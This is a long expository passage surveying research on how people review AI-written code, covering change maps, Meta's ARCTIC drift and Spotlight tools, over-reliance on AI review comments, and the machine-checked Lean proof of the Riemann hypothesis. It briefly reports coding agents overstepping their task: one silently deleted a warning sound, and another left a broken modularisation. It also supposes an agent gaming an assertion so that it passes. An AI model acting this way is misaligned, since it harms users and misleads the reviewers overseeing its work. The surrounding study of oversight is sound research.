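In an experiment reported in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018), 28 developers reviewed either one large change or the same work split into smaller ones. Reviewers of the smaller changes reported fewer false problems and looked for context more often, but they found no more defects and understood the reasons for the change no better. Splitting up a change isn't the same as mapping it, but the result shows that a clearer presentation can alter how people review without helping them find more defects.

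Some newer tools do map the change under review, such as CG-Diff (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026). GitHub lists a diff file by file, while CG-Diff starts with a changed function and puts the changed functions it calls underneath, whichever files they are in. In 15 pull requests the researchers examined, 58 of the 110 called functions that a reviewer needed to read were in a different file from their callers. Seven developers tried both views and navigated more directly with CG-Diff, though changes outside any function were harder to notice. CG-Diff is also less useful when the changed functions don't call each other. In a typical pull request, only 30% of changed functions called, or were called by, another changed function.

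Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rasoi* (2026), tested a map of code changes with twelve developers, who used it for a week on their own projects with their usual coding agents. Rasoi compares maps of the program from before and after the agent's work, and colours the parts that the agent added, altered or removed.

The map led several people to problems they hadn't been looking for. One developer asked the agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust", then saw a removal on the map and discovered that the agent had deleted a warning sound. Another asked the agent to split a program into modules, saw no new modules on the map, then ran the code and found that it was broken. Like users of the reflexion models described earlier, these developers compared the map with what they expected to see.

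Reviewers need to catch mistakes like these, and none of the experiments above tested for them. But Sahni and colleagues had no comparison group, and an ordinary diff would also have shown the deleted sound, though perhaps among many other lines. Nobody counted the problems that people missed. Ten of the 12 developers said they felt more confident in their understanding of the program, but they may not have understood it better.

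Rasoi also depends on the coding agent to draw the maps. If the agent had left the warning sound off the first map, the sound's removal would not have shown up as a change.

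## Can a tool tell reviewers where to look?

A map of a change leaves reviewers to decide which parts to read closely. ARCTIC, which Meta rolled out in stages in spring 2026, is meant to make that decision for them. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik et al., 2026) describes how it infers what the developer wanted, compares this with what the agent's code does, and picks out the few regions of the diff that most need human attention. If it finds few concerns, the change's author can approve it before any colleague has read it.

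### A small diff, step by step

Suppose a developer at the online shop tells a coding agent that customers who click "Refund" twice get paid twice. The developer asks the agent to fix this and to tell customers that their refund has already gone through. The agent returns a 60-line diff that touches three files. ARCTIC then uses language models for four steps:

1. *Intent.* A model reads the conversation, the diff's title and summary, any plan the agent wrote and any linked documents, but not the code. It lists the developer's goals, which are to stop double refunds and to inform the customer.
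2. *Backtranslation.* A model reads the code without the conversation or the author's summary, and lists what the diff does. The program now looks for an earlier refund before paying, shows a message if it finds one, and tries up to three times to send the receipt if the email fails.
3. *Drift.* A model compares the two lists and scores the gap from 0 to 100. The score rises if the agent ignored a request, or if it made unrequested changes that add risk or lengthen the review. Helpful extras don't count. Here the agent met both goals, but nobody asked for the repeated emails, which might send a customer three receipts. The model gives a score of 30, which falls under "moderate drift".
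4. *Spotlight.* A model proposes regions of the diff that may contain problems. A second pass discards any that fail one of five tests, such as whether the claim about the code is correct and whether a senior engineer would accept the comment. ARCTIC ranks the rest by severity and shows the top few, with a reason for each. In this diff, it highlights the lines that resend the receipt.

The diff has a worse problem, which is that the program can still pay a refund twice. Billing checks for an earlier refund and Ledger records the new one, so if two clicks arrive at almost the same moment, the program can check twice before it has recorded anything. The drift score is unlikely to reflect this, because "looks for an earlier refund before paying" describes the code fairly and matches the request. Drift mainly shows whether the agent attempted the right task. Spotlight is meant to find mistakes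 in how the agent did it, but in this example it highlighted something else.

To decide what Spotlight should look for, Maddila and colleagues sorted review comments at Meta into six themes. Correctness accounted for 44.4% of human comments but only 25.5% of those from Meta's existing AI reviewer, and security for 19.1% of human comments but only 2.0% of the AI's. Best practices made up 30.8% of the AI's comments and 7.2% of the human ones. This comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because the human comments were selected from those that had led to code changes, while the AI's included many that people had ignored. The AI comments that people acted on covered nearly the same mix of themes as the human ones.

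### How well each step works

The researchers tested intent prediction on 121 AI-written diffs. The model scored an F1 of 0.86, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted goals that were right with the share of true goals that the model found. A cheaper version that used a single prompt scored 0.84. A member of the research team labeled the true goals using the same kinds of material that the model read, so the test mostly shows that the model interprets a conversation much as a researcher does. During the rollout, engineers gave a thumbs-up to 101 of the 112 intent summaries they rated, which is better evidence that the summaries matched what developers wanted.

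For drift, people scored 118 diffs using the same rules as the model. The counts in the last column follow from the published rates.

| Category that people chose | Diffs | Diffs the model put in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment (0–10) | 24 | 20 |
| Minor drift (11–25) | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate drift (26–50) | 20 | 7 |
| Significant drift (51–75) | 25 | 9 |
| Major drift (76–100) | 31 | 26 |

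The model chose the same category as people for 64% of the diffs, but only for about a third of those in the two categories below "major". Yet the study's main measure of agreement, *quadratic weighted kappa*, was 0.907, which is very high. It equals 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

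Each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the two categories, so an error of one category adds 1 to the total and an error of four adds 16. Most of the model's errors were small and barely lowered kappa. The researchers also chose similar numbers of diffs from every category. If most everyday diffs have little drift, chance disagreement would be lower among them, and the same errors would give a lower kappa.

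Small errors can still matter if a team uses the score to decide which diffs need a second reader. People rated 76 of the diffs as having moderate drift or worse, and the published rates imply that the model gave 6 to 11 of them a score of 25 or less. Reasonable people might also disagree about the refund diff, since anyone who likes the idea of resending failed receipts would call its drift minor.

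Spotlight had the hardest test. Of 298 diffs, 208 contained at least one problem that a human reviewer had pointed out and that was visible from the diff alone. At least one of Spotlight's top five findings identified a real defect in 9.8% of those 208 diffs, or about 20. Meta's older AI reviewer did so in 3.0%, or about six, and took almost six minutes per diff, compared with less than one for Spotlight. Spotlight is clearly better, but its findings matched only 9.7% of the known problems, and someone who read only the regions it highlighted would have missed most of the rest.

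Treating a lack of highlights as a good sign is also risky. Spotlight flagged 58% of the problem diffs as needing a comment and missed the other 42%. If the published score for all 298 diffs is a simple average, Spotlight did not flag about 62% of the 90 clean ones. At those rates, if 20 in every 100 diffs had a problem, Spotlight would leave about eight of those 20 and about 50 of the other 80 unflagged. Around 14% of the unflagged diffs would then have a problem, compared with 20% of all diffs. If the score is a simple average, the older reviewer did not flag about 95% of the clean diffs, so Spotlight found more problems partly by commenting more often.

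Judging a tool against human comments gives it no credit for real bugs that the original reviewers missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. On 1,000 changes to open-source programs, the best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs with its top five comments. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% about five months earlier. Maddila and colleagues tested Spotlight with the older Opus 4.5, so a current model would probably do much better than 10%, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

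However, in the same study, the AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, which is closer to Meta's situation. They were also worse at finding bugs in large, varied changes and bugs that involve several parts of a program, where human reviewers most need help. Some of them relied on misleading descriptions of the change. ARCTIC's backtranslation step avoids this problem by hiding the author's summary, but Spotlight reads the summary along with the code.

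### The rollout at Meta

Code authors saw the drift score only if they used a new version of the review page. Maddila and colleagues compared successive versions of the same diff, keeping 193 pairs in which the earlier version scored above 25 and the author's goals stayed much the same. Scores fell by 11.82 points on average. They fell by roughly 15 points in the 94 pairs whose authors saw the score and by roughly nine in the other 99, a difference of 5.76 points.

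These authors had chosen the new page themselves, so they may have been more careful than their coworkers or working on changes that were easier to correct, as Maddila and colleagues acknowledge. The statistical evidence is also borderline. The reported p-value of 0.026 counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.05, and a second test that makes fewer assumptions gave 0.063.

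Even if showing the score caused the whole difference, the code may have improved less than the score did. The researchers measured improvement with the same score that authors could see, so authors may have focused on lowering it. In the refund diff, deleting the repeated emails would bring the score close to zero, but the shop would still sometimes pay twice.

Some teams then opted in to *self-review*. When drift is low and Spotlight highlights nothing, the author can declare the diff correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague. Authors declared 37% of the eligible diffs correct and merged 76% of those without waiting. Meta has attributed no defects to self-reviewed diffs, but engineers reverted (undid) 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard diffs.

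Neither result means much without the number of self-reviewed diffs, which Maddila and colleagues don't give. A revert rate of 0.33% implies at least about 300 diffs, since one revert in 300 is 0.33%. If there were only 300, the true revert rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2%, and the true defect rate could be as high as 1%. If there were 3,000 diffs and ten reverts, the higher revert rate would be much harder to attribute to chance.

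Maddila and colleagues consider the revert rate acceptable for an early version. But the self-reviewed diffs had already passed ARCTIC's checks, so one would expect engineers to revert fewer of them than usual. Engineers also revert changes for reasons other than defects, and teams that volunteer for a new process may work on different kinds of code. The count of zero defects covers only a few months, and it depends on somebody noticing each fault and tracing it to the right diff, which could take a long time if the fault only made a shop pay an occasional double refund.

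The early rollout caused no known disaster, but it can't show that self-review is as safe as having a colleague read the code. Self-review also removes the person most likely to notice a mistake in the request, and the drift score won't reveal such a mistake because it takes the developer's goals as given.

### What happens to the rest of the code

Highlighting some lines may lead reviewers to read the others less carefully. Maddila and colleagues didn't measure this, but earlier code review experiments give some idea of what to expect.

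GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically, which unintentionally directs reviewers' attention. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied 219,476 pull requests from popular Java projects and found that files near the top of the list received more comments. They then asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change with five short files. They planted one defect in the first file and one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants.

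In one file, the code failed to give a discount to customers at membership level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people found the defect (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The odds of finding it (the number who did divided by the number who didn't) were 64% lower in last place. The other defect was a missing `break` statement that doubled the shipping cost for British customers. More people also found this one when its file came first (52% against 43%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Even so, more than 70% thought position had made no difference to whether they found each defect.

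The effect appeared in a change of only about 250 lines. Real projects show a much weaker pattern. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. It was for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the size of the change may explain some of that small gap. The measure is also crude, because it identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error".

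Pull request size had a clearer effect on where reviewers commented. With each extra file in a pull request, the odds that any given file would receive a comment fell by 8.7%, so ten extra files lowered them by about 60%. But files with comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so a busy discussion is poor evidence that someone has checked the code thoroughly. Comments may still help, since reviewers may leave them on files that already look troublesome.

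Reviewers might do better if a tool grouped related code instead of listing files alphabetically. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 people, nearly all professionals, review one small change and two larger ones. The tool grouped related code in some of the larger reviews and scattered it in others. Eighteen people reviewed one larger change in the better order and the other in the worse order, with files kept intact. They found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse, but results varied so much between people that the difference could be due to chance. The other comparisons were also inconclusive.

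The size of the change mattered much more than the order. Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the larger ones. The gap also appeared within a single type of defect, in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, 76% of reviewers found the one such defect, but only 36% found a similar one in a larger change when that change came next. Directing reviewers to a small part of a diff could therefore be very useful if it is the right part.

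Baum and colleagues also measured working memory by asking 45 of the participants to remember letters while doing sums. People with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that require combining information from several places in the code (a correlation of 0.24), but there was no such link for other defects. The double refund requires combining information, since the reviewer has to connect the lookup in Billing with the record in Ledger. If a tool highlights only the lookup, the reviewer will read a few lines that look correct. AI reviewers are also weak on bugs that span several parts of a program, so the tool and the person are likely to miss the same bugs.

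### Reviewers who start from an AI's comments

The closest test of a tool like Spotlight predates coding agents. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short programs containing 48 planted problems, including logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation. The study compared three groups of 24 reviews. In the first, developers started without any comments. In the second, they started with comments from ChatGPT, then running GPT-4. In the third, they started with comments covering every planted problem, which the researchers had prepared but presented as an AI's work.

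| | No AI comments | ChatGPT's comments | Comments on every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT reported. ChatGPT's comments covered 42% of the planted problems on average, yet the final reviews covered no more of them than reviews by people who started without comments. The developers added little of their own. They mostly stayed on the lines that ChatGPT commented on, and the extra problems in their reviews tended to be minor. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance. But there was no sign that the comments saved time, even when they were all correct, because people still had to read and check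 them. Meta's trials of suggested fixes found a similar demand on people's time.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the tool. Let c be the share of problems that the tool points out, and u the chance that a reviewer finds a problem that the tool has missed. If the reviewer accepts every correct comment, then:

share of problems found = c + (1 − c) × u

In the ChatGPT group, c was 0.42 and the total was about 0.50, so u was about 0.14. People without AI comments found about half of the problems, so the comments seem to have cut reviewers' chance of finding any other problem by more than two-thirds. The next table applies this to weaker and stronger tools.

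| Share of problems the tool points out | Total found if reviewers neglect the rest (u = 0.14) | Total found if they read the rest as usual (u = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, about Spotlight's result | 23% | 55% |
| 42%, ChatGPT in the experiment | 50% | 71% |
| 72%, Claude Opus 5 on open-source bugs | 76% | 86% |

These totals are only illustrative. They combine averages with medians and use tool results from different kinds of problem. A tool that highlights very little may also distract people less than ChatGPT's long reviews did. But the totals suggest that a weak tool could do more harm than good, while a strong one could help even if reviewers hardly look beyond what it highlights. With a strong tool, the remaining problems would mostly be ones that are hard for AI to detect, and reviewers would pay them little attention.

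Not every experiment has found this kind of neglect. Fregnan and colleagues cite one by Spadini and colleagues, in which reviewers could see an existing comment about one bug. The comment didn't make them overlook other types of bugs, and it reminded some of them to check for problems they don't usually look for. But a full review, much more than a single comment, can give the impression that someone has already covered everything. Spotlight falls between the two, showing a few regions with a reason for each. Such explanations can make people overconfident.

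Tufano and colleagues recommend showing AI comments only after the reviewer has finished reading. This protects the reviewer's own judgement but saves no time, and it isn't practical when a diff is too long to read in full. Rahman and colleagues suggest that review tools show which files someone has opened, commented on or left untouched, so that a reviewer can at least see what has been skipped. A reviewer with two hours for a very long diff could also spend some of that time checking randomly chosen lines that the tool didn't highlight. If those lines contain problems as often as the highlighted ones do, the highlights aren't worth following.

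## Do explanations make reviewers more accurate or only more confident?

An explanation helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can tell when it is wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Assertions are statements of what should be true, like the one that broke page refreshing in Bun. Some researchers want AI models to write assertions so that people can review those instead of the whole program. An assertion is much shorter than the code it describes, and the computer can check it each time the program runs.

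### Judging a one-line statement

Suppose the online shop sends a voucher to everyone who ordered in both January and February:

```
customers = sorted(set(january) & set(february))
assert customers == sorted(c for c in january if c in february)
send_vouchers(customers)
```

The first line lists those customers alphabetically, with each name appearing once. The second line, the assertion, describes who should be on the list and stops the program if the list is different. The description counts orders instead of people, although it looks right. If Ana ordered twice in January and once in February, it includes her twice, so the program stops even though the list was correct. A coding agent that had to make the assertion pass might send Ana two vouchers.

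This is a simplified version of an assertion from the experiment. Only 10% of the participants who saw the original noticed it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised it was right.

The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions written by an older AI model. They saw each assertion with a short Python function and a description of the function's purpose, and they had to assume that the function was correct. About half the assertions were wrong, meaning they would reject at least one correct result.

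Participants correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. Programming experience made no measurable difference.

The reviewers' approval still gave some information, because they accepted 74% of the correct assertions and only 51% of the incorrect ones. If one assertion in ten were wrong before review, about 7% of the approved assertions would be wrong at those rates. The reviewers would also have rejected about a quarter of the correct assertions.

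### What the comments added

Most of the assertions came with a comment describing them in English. Some comments were accurate, some added a condition that wasn't in the assertion, some left out one that was, and some did both. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted in a preregistered plan that comments would help, but they found no overall benefit, even from accurate comments.

Comments that left out a condition did the most harm. With these, the odds of a correct judgement (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 0.58 times the odds with an accurate comment, which would lower a score of 67% to about 54%. People who read the incomplete comments were also more confident than people who had no comment (4.25 out of 5, against 3.99). Summaries also tend to go wrong by leaving things out.

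The evidence about comments is weaker than the evidence about assertions. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.037, and the researchers didn't correct for making several comparisons. They hadn't planned to compare correct and incorrect assertions, but the gap between the two is far too large to be due to chance.

Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning on five assertions each. They did best when they could match each condition in the assertion to a phrase in the function's description. That method exposes a missing condition but not a subtle mistake like counting Ana twice. Trying an example would expose that mistake, but the programmers mostly tried examples to confirm a suspicion they already had. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included seven of the 11 errors.

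People have to do the same job with any interface that offers a short statement in place of code, such as an outline, a line of pseudocode or ARCTIC's list of what a diff does. Participants in this experiment had an easy version of the job because the function was only a few lines long and stayed in view. With the code hidden, they would have had less to compare the statement with. English sentences may be easier to judge than a dense line of Python, but the experiment didn't test them on their own. Newer models would also write fewer wrong assertions, though the remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

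An assertion can also be correct but check too little, like the shop's early specification that allowed orders to go missing. Participants rated how completely each assertion described the function it checks. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of bugs the assertion would catch.

Explanations can also make people trust an AI reviewer more. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues had 34 people review nine small changes with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject each one. Average trust was 3.41 out of 5 with the recommendation alone and 3.99 with review comments and detailed explanations attached to the code. People followed the recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when they had the comments without the detailed explanations. Gao and colleagues think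 fuller explanations may lead people to question the AI more. But they measured how often people agreed with GPT-4o, which can be wrong, rather than how accurate people's decisions were.

### Two ways to get a decision wrong

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of faulty changes that reviewers accept, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of sound changes that they reject. A summary can lower one while raising the other.

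The summary of the shop's refund function reads "Refunds the order and emails a receipt." A reviewer who compares this with the request sees no problem and accepts the change, even though the code can pay a refund twice. A reviewer who read the code might notice the bug. But people who read code also reject some sound changes, perhaps because they misread a complicated condition, and a summary that hides the condition removes that risk.

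Suppose reviewers decide on 100 changes, 20 of them faulty. They take 30 minutes per change reading the code and 10 minutes reading a summary. The counts below are invented.

| | Reading the code | Reading a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 50 hours | 17 hours |
| Faulty changes accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Sound changes rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 4 |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 60% |
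| False rejection rate | 10% | 5% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 84 |

The summary saves two-thirds of the time, and reviewers make as many correct decisions. Authors would have fewer reasons to complain. The only sign of a problem is that four more faulty changes get into the program, which a team would miss unless it tracked the defects that reach its users. Few of LeadDev's respondents said their organisation does this.

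Whether the summary is worth using depends on how much time each kind of error takes up. If a needless rejection wastes an hour, the summary saves about 37 hours in all but leads to four extra faults. It is worth using if an average fault takes less than about nine hours to find, fix and make good. That may well be true for changes to page layout, but probably not for changes to how the shop pays refunds.

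Overall accuracy becomes even less informative as faults become rarer. If only five changes in 100 are faulty, a reviewer who accepts everything without looking is right 95% of the time.

### When AI criticism helps

The comments in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment described what an assertion was meant to do. A criticism instead points to a possible fault in a particular place, so the reviewer has something definite to check. The best-known early test of AI criticism used CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find problems in ChatGPT's code.

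For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent 50 minutes on each review. The researchers then compared reviews of code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes by people alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by people who started from CriticGPT's comments and could change them. Raters judged the reviews without knowing who had written them.

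| | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People who used CriticGPT mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own, much like the developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. The CriticGPT users helped mainly by removing false alarms, which is still useful because the code's author has to spend some time on each one.

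OpenAI's announcement *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) states that people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it 60% of the time. This figure is based on which of two reviews raters preferred, not on how often people made the right decision, so 50% would mean no difference.

In a separate test that was closer to a real decision, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which worked, without running either. CriticGPT's comments did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues found these hard problems by generating many solutions to each, and they suspect that a single attempt at criticism was too weak to find the remaining bugs. Another limitation is that the main experiments used short pieces of code, with no bugs that spanned several files. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the exact results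 are now mostly of historical interest.

Later experiments on other kinds of work suggest that the safest way to help people is to give them evidence and let them reach their own verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check facts in AI-written sentences. They focused on 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was unsure. People were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. This evidence raised accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

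In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at checking facts by themselves, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. The version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar pattern on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports experiments in which some kinds of help made people take much longer without consistently making them more accurate.

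An assistant can also help reviewers overall even when they sometimes over-rely on it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit. People followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following the wrong recommendations.

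For code, these results favour criticism that a reviewer can test. A reviewer who reads "This may not handle refunds safely" has to trust the AI, but can check "Two clicks within a tenth of a second both pay the refund" by trying to reproduce it. The result of that test doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is.

### Leaving the fault-finding to AI

If people are poor at spotting wrong statements about code, a team could let AI reviewers find the faults and decide what to merge. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three recent Claude models on 90 patches (proposed fixes) that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests. The researchers then used stronger tests and a further check of each patch, and classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every patch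 at three levels of effort and could read the original bug report, explore the code and run its own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Average cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

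These cases are deliberately hard, since the standard tests would have caught simpler faults. The reviews still help. If one patch in six is wrong, which is roughly the rate for Django patches that pass those tests, review by Opus at high effort would cut the share of wrong patches among the accepted ones from 16.7% to 8.8%. No people reviewed the same patches, so the experiment can't show whether a human reviewer would have done better. Shen and colleagues include developers of a tool that has an AI model review code before it goes forward, although their results give little support for relying on an AI reviewer alone.

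Across all models and effort levels, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch, and in 111 of them the AI reviewer described the defect but passed the patch anyway. It may have judged that the bug report didn't require the missing behaviour, which would often be defensible. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require what the stronger test checks, although this estimate comes from a single AI model's reading of the reports. Opus at high effort accepted only one of the six patches that clearly broke a requirement.

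In these cases, a person still has to decide what the program should do. In the shop, an AI reviewer might note that two nearly simultaneous clicks can still trigger two refunds, then pass the change because the request mentioned only a customer clicking twice. The shop's owner would surely want the double refund fixed. A team that looks only at the verdict would miss the note, so someone should read the comments on accepted changes too.

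Older models, judging simpler programs without running them, often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct programs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short programs and asked whether each met its stated requirement. On one set of about 500 exercises, each with a correct and a faulty solution, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no. When it also had to explain its objections and propose a fix, it rejected 451 correct programs, but the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to zero.

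The instructions had moved GPT-4o from one kind of error to the other. Other models changed less, and one became more lenient when it had to explain its answer. Shen and colleagues' prompt encouraged leniency by telling reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, as may the newer models and harder patches. A team that sets up an AI reviewer is therefore choosing a balance between the two errors, even if unknowingly, and the right balance depends on how much harm each error would do to that team.

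Explanations from AI reviewers can be wrong even when the verdict is right. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program, it nearly always described the symptom correctly, but it identified the right type of bug only 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the set of exercises. A developer who trusted the explanation could repair the wrong part of the code.

Running the code can settle many of these disputes. Jin and Chen built a filter that tests both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If both work and give the same results, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter overturns the rejection. On the same exercises, the filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 69% to 29% and only slightly increased the number of faulty programs accepted. But it used the exercises' own tests, and few real code changes come with tests that thorough.

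Tests can't determine what the requirement should have been. In 14% of the false rejections, the model's objection was that the program broke a rule nobody had stated. Some of these rules may be worth adopting, and only someone who knows the program's purpose can say which.

Conversely, AI reviewers can miss violations of a real rule when it isn't visible in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on faults that break a field's conventions. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance only after a plane had reached its limits for both flying hours and flights, when reaching either one should have been enough. Depending on the field and the model, AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of these faults. An aircraft engineer would know the rule and could write it down for the AI reviewer to check against.

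## If a machine has certified the result, what do people still need to understand?

The clearest case of people certifying a result without understanding it comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He published a four-page note and the proof itself in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but no conventional paper. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 28 years of full-time work to read it. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, although nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood it.

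### What the computers checked

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean handles a proof in two stages. A large program translates what the author wrote, including any shortcuts, into a very simple logical language. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the translation step by step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without knowing how the business works. The kernel's check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however badly it is written.

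Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean": is the statement right, does the code compile, does the code prove that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities went through all four and declared full confidence in the proof.

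Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, so they could be sure they were all checking the same thing. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that one of these builds ran on a machine with no network connection, and its output matched the original in all 61.5 billion bytes.

A Lean proof can compile even if its author has left a gap by writing `sorry` or declared a convenient assumption as an axiom. To check for both, Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had Lean list every axiom behind the five main theorems. Any gap or extra assumption would have appeared in the list, but it contained only three axioms, all standard in Lean. One is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a mathematician pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

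The kernel could also be wrong. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that people have recently found bugs in Lean that might let a false statement through. The communities guarded against this by running several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on an exported file containing only data, so malicious code hidden in the Lean source couldn't have interfered.

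Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, and Claude also wrote most of the proof. This is less circular than it may look, because Claude only operated the checkers and other people got the same results. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### What people had to check

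A kernel can establish that a proof supports the statement at the top of the file. It can't establish that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and for that somebody has to read the statement and know some mathematics. Slightly simplified, the version in Mathlib is:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The statement concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, its value is

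ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and there is one natural way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly one half. The Lean statement matches this. For every complex number s, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither one of those negative even numbers nor 1, then the real part of s is one half.

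The condition that s isn't 1 is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives zeta an arbitrary value at 1. The condition looks suspicious because Riemann didn't need it, but it changes nothing, since that arbitrary value isn't zero. The checkers don't check whether the condition belongs in the statement.

A different extra condition could have made the theorem worthless. If the statement had covered only numbers with a real part greater than 1, it would still have been true, and Lean would have accepted a proof. But mathematicians have known for more than a century that zeta has no zeros there.

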